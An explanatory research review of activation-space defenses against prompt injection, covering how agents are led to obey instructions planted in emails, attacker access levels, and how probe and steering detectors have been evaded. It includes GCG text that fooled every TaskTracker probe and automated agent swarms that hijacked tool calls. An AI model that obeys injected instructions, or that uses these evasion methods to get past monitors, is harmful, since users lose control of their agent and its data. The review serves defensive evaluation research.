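# Do activation-space defenses against prompt injection survive adaptive attackers?

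## What are activation-space defenses, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Activation-space defenses are safeguards for large language models that act on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Developers use them, among other things, against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page, and make it act against its user's wishes. The attacker only has to send the email or publish the page, and needs no access to the model or the user's account. Other defenses filter the incoming text, mark it as untrusted, or limit what the model may do after reading it.

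The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the problem has proved hard to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts it with an older attack that inserts commands into database queries. Programmers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

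### How an agent comes to obey an email

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, by writing commands in a set format. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the two newest emails. The model writes a call to the mail tool. Ordinary software runs the call and pastes both emails into the model's input, between markers that label them as tool output. The input is now one text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's tool call and the emails. One email is about a meeting, and the other asks its reader to send a one-word confirmation to a certain address. A sensible summary would mention that request, but the agent may send the confirmation instead, because it has a tool for sending mail and the text contains an instruction to use it.

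Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a public contest, *LLMail-Inject*, around almost exactly this scene, and 839 people took part. The one-word message is harmless, but an attacker could use the same route to send a request to forward a bank statement.

The markers are supposed to prevent this. Developers train models to give the most weight to the standing instructions, then to the user, and to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined why this ranking fails. They trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal state, which role (user, tool, its own reasoning and so on) the model assigns to each token. The training text was identical in every role except for the markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the classifiers on a short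 conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight (publicly downloadable) model from OpenAI. Theassigned role depended more on the style of the text, which an attacker controls, than on the markers, which an attacker doesn't control. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% with markers that attributed everything to the user.

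Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues also found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. It is less clear how widely this explanation applies. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found the same link between user-like readings and successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b, but on Qwen3-30B, another open-weight model, the readings did not predict which attacks succeeded. Defenders probably have to look in each model separately for whatever internal signal leads it to follow instructions in an email.

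### Activations, directions and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, carry information from one token's stream to another's, so a sentence in the middle of an email can affect what the model writes several hundred tokens later. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

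Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to properties of the text. They can average the activations from many cases in which a model followed an embedded instruction, do the same for many cases in which it ignored one, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector is a direction along which the property "this is an instruction to follow" varies, at least roughly. No single number in the stream has to encode the property on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting the layers to match, would not change the model's behavior, so the individual coordinates have no special significance.

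A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes add little to the cost of serving a request because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas using a second language model as a monitor could double that cost. One bad sentence in a long document barely changes an average over all the tokens, so they designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. Google DeepMind has put such probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a different problem from prompt injection. Their developers write that the techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success of attackers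 who adapt to them.

Activation-space defenses have two practical limits. First, reading a property from activations is easier than controlling it. Russinovich found a direction that cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, but steering along it left the attacks as successful as before. Second, the defender needs access to the model's internals while it runs. *DriftNet* (2026) notes this requirement for all the probe and attention detectors it reviews. A model's provider has that access, as does anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines, but a company that rents a model through a text interface does not.

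### Four families of defense

A detector reads the model's activations and raises an alarm if they suggest an attack. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), for example, introduced TaskTracker, which compares activations from before and after the model reads outside data, looking for signs that the model has taken on a new task. Software around the model then handles the alarm, perhaps by dropping the email or asking the user. The detector doesn't change the model itself, so any input that scores below the alarm threshold, including an attack, gets the same answer it would have got without the detector. The attacker therefore needs an email that still works on the model but produces activations the detector doesn't flag.

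Steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, or subtracts one, to weaken the model's tendency to treat retrieved text as a command. Some designs steer only when a probe fires. Others, such as CounterSteer, apply the same edit to every token of every tool result, so the attacker has no probe to evade. But harmless emails get the edit too, and strengthening it to stop more injections also makes the model worse at reading ordinary mail.

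Concept erasure aims to remove a concept from the activations, so that even a classifier trained afterward detects it no better than chance. The usual methods guarantee this only for linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the activations. A language model's later layers are not linear, and they may pick up the concept from patterns that a linear probe cannot use. Subtracting one fixed vector from every token is not erasure, because it moves all the tokens by the same amount and leaves those that belong to an instruction just as distinguishable from their neighbors. Erasure may also remove information the model needs, since an accurate summary of an email often has to report what the email asks for.

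Representation training changes the model's weights. Developers train the model to reduce a penalty, called a loss, computed on its activations, so that unwanted inputs produce different internal states. Circuit Breakers, a method from 2024, works this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that it mainly targeted jailbreaks, attacks in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules. After training, the model runs with no probe or edit attached. Many other defenses also retrain the model but don't belong to this family. SecAlign, for example, teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, but its loss is computed on the answers, not the activations.

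### What the attacker knows and can reach

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs attacks specifically against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use the term this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier system, without changing it, does not count as adaptive. In indirect prompt injection, even an attacker who knows the defense can control only the content of the tool result, not the user's request, the developer's instructions or the machines that run the model.

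Attackers differ in how much they can observe while preparing that content.

| Access | What the attacker has to work with | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | The agent's text or actions | Realistic | Realistic, and the usual case |
| Outputs with scores (gray-box) | Also some scores, such as token probabilities or a detector's confidence | Realistic | Realistic where the provider returns scores |
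| Full weights and gradients (white-box) | Every internal value, and how it responds to small changes in the input | Realistic, on the attacker's own copy | Unrealistic without a leak or an insider |
| Direct control of input vectors | Freedom to replace the token vectors with any numbers at all | Possible on the attacker's own copy, but no email can deliver it | Unrealistic |

Terms for partial access vary. Nasr and colleagues describe access to scores as a black-box setting with extra information. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

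With an open-weight model, an attacker can download the weights, rebuild the defense from its published recipe, and test emails privately for as long as they like before sending one to the real agent. They still need that agent to act for them because they don't have the victim's tools and passwords. With a hosted model, the attacker may see very little. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* never saw the assistant's replies, but the organizers told them which parts of each attempt had worked. A stranger emailing a real company would usually not get even that feedback, though an attacker who can open an account with the same service can practice on their own mailbox.

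Giving the attacker direct control of the input vectors is a laboratory test, often called an embedding-space attack. A real email arrives as text, and the model converts each token to a fixed vector for that token. In the test, the attacker skips that step and sets the vectors freely, even to values that match no real token. Every real email corresponds to some choice of vectors, so the test covers all possible emails as well as many inputs that no text could produce. A defense that held against a thorough search of that space would be unlikely to fail against text. A defense that fails the test may still hold against text, because there may be no real sentence whose vectors are close to the ones that broke it.

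Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows the design, even when a particular attacker might not. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Nasr and colleagues apply it to language models, arguing that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has ample computing power. Defenders shouldn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, because researchers publish their defenses, often with code, and an attacker can learn by sending many emails. A cipher has a key, which its owner can keep secret and replace after a leak. The nearest equivalent in an activation-space defense is the fitted direction or the probe's weights, and Russinovich assumes that the attacker may have those as well. Attackers in *LLMail-Inject* had a little less information. The organizers explained how every defense worked but withheld the system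 prompt and the exact names of the tools.

Assuming white-box access can make a test less realistic. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong and justifies them as a way to test the worst case, while describing black-box attacks as the most practical. A white-box attack that breaks a defense on an open-weight model is close to a real threat, but outsiders may find it hard to exploit the same weakness in a hosted model whose weights are secret.

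Attackers with white-box access can use gradient-guided token search, a technique that recurs throughout the literature. The search uses the model's gradients to pick candidate token swaps in the attacker's text, then keeps the swaps that bring the attack closer to its goal. Its best-known version is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient).

### How researchers measure survival

To survive at a given level of attacker access, a defense should rarely let attacks built against it at that level achieve their goal, and it should still let the agent do its job. Testing this takes separate measures of attack success and task performance.

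Detector papers often report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Recall at a fixed false positive rate, the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag a given share of harmless inputs, is more informative because ROC AUC covers every possible threshold and a working system uses only one. At a false positive rate of 5%, someone who receives 100 harmless emails a day will see about five false alarms a day. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a probe on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that caught every plain injection at that rate. After a white-box attacker optimized text against the probe, it caught 47.5%.

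To succeed end to end, an attacker's email must both escape the detector and get the model to carry out the injected instruction. In the first phase of *LLMail-Inject*, most undetected emails failed to do the second. Of about 371,000 submissions, 362,000 reached the assistant and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails got the assistant to call its mail tool, and about 3,000 got it to send the right content to the right address, which is less than 1% of all submissions. The detectors flagged another 183,000 emails, and 34,000 of these (19%) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones.

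Abdelnabi and colleagues take the difference as a sign of a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal. That is plausible, but some of the difference must come from emails too mild to count as attacks, which evade any detector and accomplish nothing. These emails make a detector look worse than it is if researchers count evasions, and make an attacker look weaker if they count successes per submission.

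An attack success rate also means little without the attacker's goal. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool that the attacker chose, such as when it sends the confirmation nobody asked for. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call its user wanted but with one detail changed, such as when it sends a reply meant for a colleague to a different address. Attacks are harder to classify when the user has said "do whatever the email asks", because the user has delegated authority to the email and an agent that obeys is arguably doing its job. Russinovich leaves delegated authority outside CounterSteer's scope for that reason. The success rate also depends on how strictly success is defined. Among the flagged emails in *LLMail-Inject*, 34,000 succeeded if a call to the mail tool is enough, and 21,400 if the address and the content must both be right.

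An attack's success rate per attempt can make a defense look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

Any security figure has to be reported with benign utility, meaning how well the defended system does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking it, because an agent that refuses to handle email can't be attacked through email. Russinovich measured something close to this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. A simple filter on the agent's tools reduced the share of successful attacks to zero, but left the agent with 10.9% of its normal performance. In his own tests, he rejects any configuration that is secure because the model fails to act. Utility under attack should be measured separately, because a filter that deletes a poisoned email also deletes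 whatever the user needed from it.

Small tests also leave an attack's true success rate uncertain, even when every attempt fails. If an attack fails 12 times out of 12, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate that still works when there are no successes, runs from 0 to about 24%. For 0 successes in 52 attempts, the upper end is about 7%. With no successes in n attempts, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard deviations for 95% confidence. Lowering the upper end to 5% takes 73 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes about 380.

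Both of these zeros come from tests of CounterSteer, and Russinovich says that readers should judge a zero by its interval. The 0 of 12 is for a gradient-guided attack that succeeded in 5 of 12 cases on the undefended model. The interval for 5 of 12 is also wide, from about 19% to 68%, and slightly overlaps the interval for 0 of 12. The difference is probably real, but 12 cases are too few to show how large it is.

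Even a narrow interval describes only the attack that researchers ran. It is calculated as if the attempts were independent draws from a fixed pool, while a real attacker looks for one email that works and sends it again. An attack may also fail only because it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. The designers of almost all these defenses had reported good results against their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen with well-known tools.

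Strong attacks are harder to build in text, because an attacker can only change whole tokens and small changes of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for this reason, so when GCG fails against a defense, its search may have got stuck. They generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly, and consider human red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to break it, the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defense.

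## What happened to earlier defenses once attackers adapted to them?

The longest record of attacks on activation-space defenses comes from image classifiers. The attacker alters a picture, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that the network misclassifies it. By 2017 designers had largely failed to make networks classify such pictures correctly, so many tried to detect them instead. Several of their detectors used activations from the network's hidden layers, on the theory that an altered picture would look unusual there even if it looked normal to a person.

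### Detectors that read hidden layers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The attacker either didn't know about the detector, knew everything about it, or knew how it was trained but didn't have the trained detector itself. The attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten. Six did much worse than their designers had reported even against the attacker who didn't know about them.

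Metzen and colleagues' detector was a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, much like a probe. It caught 99% of pictures altered by simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures while flagging 28% of normal ones. When they attacked with full knowledge of the detector, they could fool it and the classifier together. This took changes 34% larger on average than without the detector, but they were still invisible. They also attacked a separate copy of the detector, trained on different data. Of the pictures that fooled the copy, 84% also fooled the original, or 98% with somewhat larger changes. Keeping a probe's weights secret may therefore give little protection if the attacker can train a similar probe.

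Li and colleagues used a defense even closer to a linear probe. It ran a series of linear classifiers, one for each of several hidden layers, and any of them could reject a picture. They had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of altered pictures with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner retrained that classifier on examples of their own stronger attack. On the digits, it still caught only 62% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 37% of normal ones. The whole series rejected 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal photographs.

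A third detector, by Feinman and colleagues, compared a picture's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training pictures from the same class, and flagged the picture if its activations were unusual. On the photographs, it scored the altered picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time. It did better on the digits, where an attacker with full knowledge had to nearly double the average change to evade it, enough that people could begin to notice.

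Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors had picked up features of particular attacks, which other altered pictures need not share. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same problem with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how a picture's activations are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbors. The detector's designers said they had meant it as a research tool, though they had also tried an adaptive attack against it and reported that the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

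"Attacks Meet Interpretability" (AmI), a 2018 defense for face recognition, came closer to steering. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes how AmI finds the neurons associated with features that people recognize, such as eyes and noses, then strengthens those neurons and weakens the others. AmI compares the edited network's answer with the original's and rejects the picture if they differ, on the reasoning that a correct answer should depend on the recognizable features and so should not change after the edit. Unlike steering, AmI uses the edited network only to detect attacks, not to produce the final answer.

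*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) describes an attack that worked for every picture. AmI detected 0% of the attacks, while still flagging 9.9% of normal pictures. Carlini generated altered pictures using only the original network until one also fooled the edited network, which took a median of 25 attempts. The paper that introduced AmI had not said what kind of attacker it was supposed to stop.

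*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes part of this result. It reports that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and still detects Carlini's attack under different ones, so the 0% may not apply to every version. But Carlini's attack never targeted the detector, so it was not adaptive in the strict sense. Detecting it with other settings is weak evidence that AmI would stop an attack that does target the detector.

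Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated a more general way past such detectors, which is to make an altered input imitate a normal input's internal state. One of the thirteen defenses they tested added random noise to a picture and looked for unusual shifts in the classifier's final-layer scores. Its designers had reported a 71.4% detection rate. With full access, Tramèr and colleagues made altered pictures whose scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught 10% to 17% of them, depending on the version, and none after they refined the attack. They found that this kind of imitation works against many detectors, but they add that it is harder against networks that have been through adversarial training (discussed below).

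### Defenses that hide the gradient

Many image defenses looked strong because they broke the attacker's search method. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The attacker changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats the process. This search fails if a defense makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, but there may be just as many images that fool the classifier as before, and other search methods can still find them.

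Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues worked around the hidden gradients and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero every time the network runs. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single step along the gradient, but the randomness makes one gradient a poor predictor of how the network will behave on its next run. Once Athalye and colleagues accounted for this, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% while changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

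Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the network's error changes in sudden jumps with flat stretches between them. The gradient at any point reflects only the flat stretch around it. The designers intended this effect, and reported 50% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient over a wider area, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

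Researchers can check for hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Attacks fail even when the attacker may change the picture without limit, which should defeat any classifier.
- Random guessing finds damaging pictures that the gradient search missed.
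- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Some of the original papers already contained these signs. The attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector could change the picture without limit, so its 0% success rate should have raised doubts about the attack. In the paper on thermometer encoding, which represents each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, the defended network kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on pictures made to fool a different network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defended network's accuracy to 30%. They warn that the list may not cover every case, so a defense that shows none of the signs could still be hiding its gradients.

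A poorly chosen attack can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector that randomly switched off neurons, the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly robust defense, but they traced the attack's failure to how they had set up their search and abandoned that approach.

### Backdoor detectors and separable activations

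In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a small part of a model's training data so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. Backdoor attacks are quite different from prompt injection, but some defenses against them assume, as many injection probes do, that good and bad inputs form separate groups in activation space. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, looks for an unusual cluster in its activations, deletes the pictures in that cluster and retrains the model.

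In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested four such detectors on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter some training data but could not control the training process. They compared six earlier attacks with two of their own, designed to keep the groups from separating. Attack success here means that the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to a picture with the trigger.

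| Detector | Poisoned pictures removed, six earlier attacks | Poisoned pictures removed, two adaptive attacks | Attack success after removal and retraining, two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

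SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defenses, had removed nearly all the poisoned pictures from every earlier attack while deleting only 0.2% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues explain that the earlier attacks trained the model to respond to the trigger alone, which produced a strong signal unrelated to anything else in the picture. An attacker could avoid that signal by making the model combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary content.

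The adaptive attacks had limits. They used 150 mislabeled pictures, and became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number to 1,000. With no defense in place, one of the two attacks worked 77% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. A linear boundary fitted using knowledge of which pictures were poisoned also still partly separated them from the rest. A defender with labeled examples of an attack, which the designer of a probe usually has, might therefore do better than these detectors, but would have no labels for a new attack.

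*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a defense must assume something about the data or the attack, because detecting backdoors is otherwise not a well-defined task. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### The exception: adversarial training

One defense, adversarial training, partly held up. It trains the network on altered pictures with the correct labels attached. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) repeatedly runs a strong attack against the current network to find the changes that harm it most, then trains the network on the resulting pictures. Because the attack adapts as the network improves, the network never faces a fixed set of examples that it could memorize. The paper argues that a network trained this way should also resist a wide range of other attacks that use gradients.

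Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the results reported for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the trained network still classified 47% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. None of the defenses with hidden gradients tested under the same conditions classified more than 9% correctly on its own. Adversarial training also showed none of the five warning signs.

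That robustness was limited, however, and more than half of the pictures still fooled the network. Training on one kind of change gave only limited protection against others, and researchers had found the method difficult to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Adding a second defense could also weaken the network. Adversarial training combined with either thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All was less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its examples, and if a second defense hides the gradients from that attack, the network learns to resist only weak examples.

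OpenAI has since applied the same principle to language models on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes training an attacking model together with a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. It calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model to prompt injection at that time, but also writes that robustness "remains far from solved." This method trains on the model's behavior, not its activations, so it shows only that the principle can be used with text.

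### Twelve language-model defenses

By 2025, language-model researchers were repeating some of the earlier mistakes. Nasr and colleagues observed that most tested new defenses on fixed collections of old attacks, or ran a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), they retested twelve defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks.

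Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as in the image work. The second was a language model that proposed attacks and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when they succeeded. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attacks. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defense, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to work. They used the gradient attack only once, on a defense called RPO.

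| Approach | Defenses | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for making an agent carry out an injected task; up to 98% for getting a harmful answer from RPO |
| Retraining the model | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96–100%, with a different goal for each defense |
| Separate models that filter text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard and 90% or more for the others, for making an agent carry out an injected task |
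| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task against Data Sentinel; 95% for making an agent carry out an injected task against MELON |

Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The figures can't be used to rank the defenses because the tests, goals and attackers differed, and Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to rank them.

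Results also depended on the model behind the defense. Without a defense, the search program succeeded in every test case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a designer who tested a defense on that model with only the standard attack would have reported a perfect score even if the defense did nothing. PIGuard had a better result, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

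Knowing how a defense worked helped attackers, but they didn't always need that knowledge. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about this check and in 95% with the details.

In the contest, people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing text for an agent to find in its tool results. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defenses were in place. They beat every challenge. The search program had also attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on all 29 combinations, while the program succeeded in 69% of cases with up to 800 tries each. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it combines the successes of many people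 but counts only one run of the program. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75% of cases, and the other two did worse than the program.

Of the twelve defenses, only Circuit Breakers acts on the model's internal representations, and Nasr and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, not prompt injection. None of the twelve was an activation probe, a steering method or a form of concept erasure. For activation-space defenses, the study is mainly a precedent. It shows that language-model defenses tested only against old or weak attacks can fail against adaptive ones, as image defenses did.

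### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Carlini and Wagner fooled an image classifier and its detector with the same picture, and Nasr and colleagues got the same text past a filter and the model behind it. An attacker facing a probe on a language model's activations similarly needs one input that gets past both the probe and the model, but finding such an input is different in text than in images.

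Gradients are a much less reliable guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images, because a text attacker has to replace whole tokens, while an image attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount and add up many small improvements. Embedding-space attacks are the closest equivalent to the image attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that gradient-based attacks are also less effective on larger and newer models.

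Text attacks are also less constrained than image attacks. Image researchers required an altered picture to stay close to the original, which gave adversarial training a definite range of changes to cover. Someone writing a malicious email can say anything in any style or language, and there is no agreed limit on the attacks a defense must withstand.

Expert humans have routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models, whereas simple programs beat image defenses far better than any person could. It now looks possible to automate at least some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this could not be done because each defense needed its own analysis. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents given a library of existing white-box attacks invented new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. Against one OpenAI safety model, the new attacks succeeded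 on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for the old ones. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained attacker produced more working injections than human red-teamers had in scenarios from a 2025 contest.

By late 2026, attacks that people had written for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and results. The agents tried to make Gemini 4 Argon call a harmless tool unrelated to its user's request, with Google's external defenses switched off and the model's reasoning hidden from them. Agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and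 in 34 within 320.

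## Do detectors that read activations survive inputs optimized against them?

Abdelnabi and colleagues built TaskTracker in 2024 to detect indirect prompt injection from a model's activations. Other researchers have since designed an attack specifically against it, so it is a good case for checking whether activation detectors have the failures that Carlini and Wagner found in image detectors.

### How TaskTracker works

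Before an agent opens an email, its input contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request, which TaskTracker's designers assume are trustworthy. If the model's activations suggest that it has more to do after reading the email than before, the extra task probably came from the email. TaskTracker looks for this change in four steps:

1. It puts the user's request into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. It runs the model on this text, without letting it write an answer, and records the last token's activations at each layer.
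2. It adds the retrieved text to the request, runs the model again and records the last token's activations again.
3. At each layer, it subtracts the first set of activations from the second.
4. It passes the difference at each chosen layer to that layer's own probe, a logistic-regression classifier.

For layer l, the difference and the probe's score are:

Δₗ = hₗ(request + data) − hₗ(request)

pₗ = σ(wₗ · Δₗ + bₗ)

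Here hₗ is the last token's activation vector, and the probe learns the weight vector wₗ and the constant bₗ. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a high score suggests an injection.

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so one probe can serve many requests, but the probe is still linear. The expanded formula contains wₗ · hₗ(request + data) minus wₗ · hₗ(request), and nothing in the email can change the second term. An attacker only has to lower the first term far enough, but can't be sure how far that is without knowing the user's request.

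Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary passages, some with an unrelated task inserted, such as a trivia question. They included jailbreaks and malicious instructions only in the test data. On each of six models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer had a ROC AUC above 0.99. Probes at the first layer did much worse. On Microsoft's Phi-3 3.8B, the ROC AUC was 0.724 at layer 0 and between 0.993 and 0.998 at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31. On Meta's Llama-3 8B, it was 0.738 at layer 0 and between 0.955 and 0.994 at the other four layers.

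Later layers seem to encode whether a passage contains an instruction, not only its topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted questions into passages, either asking the model to answer them or working them into the prose. At layer 7 of Phi-3, the probe could barely tell the two apart, with a ROC AUC of 0.577 (0.5 is chance). At layers 15, 23 and 31, the AUC was 0.989 or higher.

A high TaskTracker score indicates that the model has come across an instruction, whether or not the model goes on to obey it. A second version of TaskTracker uses a small neural network to measure the distance between the "before" and "after" activations, and the distances were about the same for injections that the model carried out as for those it ignored.

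Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried two hand-written attacks meant to make an injected task's activations resemble those of the user's own task. Both failed against the distance-based version of TaskTracker. On Llama-3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean inputs, 1.30 for ordinary injections, and 1.18 and 1.40 for the two attacks. They thought optimized attacks would be harder to build against TaskTracker than against other detectors, because the same text would have to work with user requests the attacker might not know. They didn't claim TaskTracker was immune, and they entered it in *LLMail-Inject* so that people could attack it.

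### One text that fooled five probes

Rahman and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, tested the optimized attack that Abdelnabi and colleagues had expected to be difficult. Their attacker can change only the retrieved text, but has white-box access to the model and all five probes while preparing it. They used GCG, the gradient-guided token search, to find one piece of text per model that would make the probes classify poisoned inputs as clean. They then added that text to about 31,000 poisoned test inputs.

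| Probes fooled | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 93.91% | 99.63% |
| The four after layer 0 | 95.28% | 99.63% |
| At least three of the five | 99.79% | 99.99% |

Without the added text, only 0.17% of the poisoned inputs fooled all five Llama-3 probes. With it, a defender who raised an alarm whenever any probe fired would have caught about 6% of the poisoned inputs on Phi-3 and 0.4% on Llama-3. Reading several layers gave almost no protection because the attacker could optimize against all of them together. The defender also gained little from the attacker not knowing the user's request, since the same text worked across the many requests in the test set.

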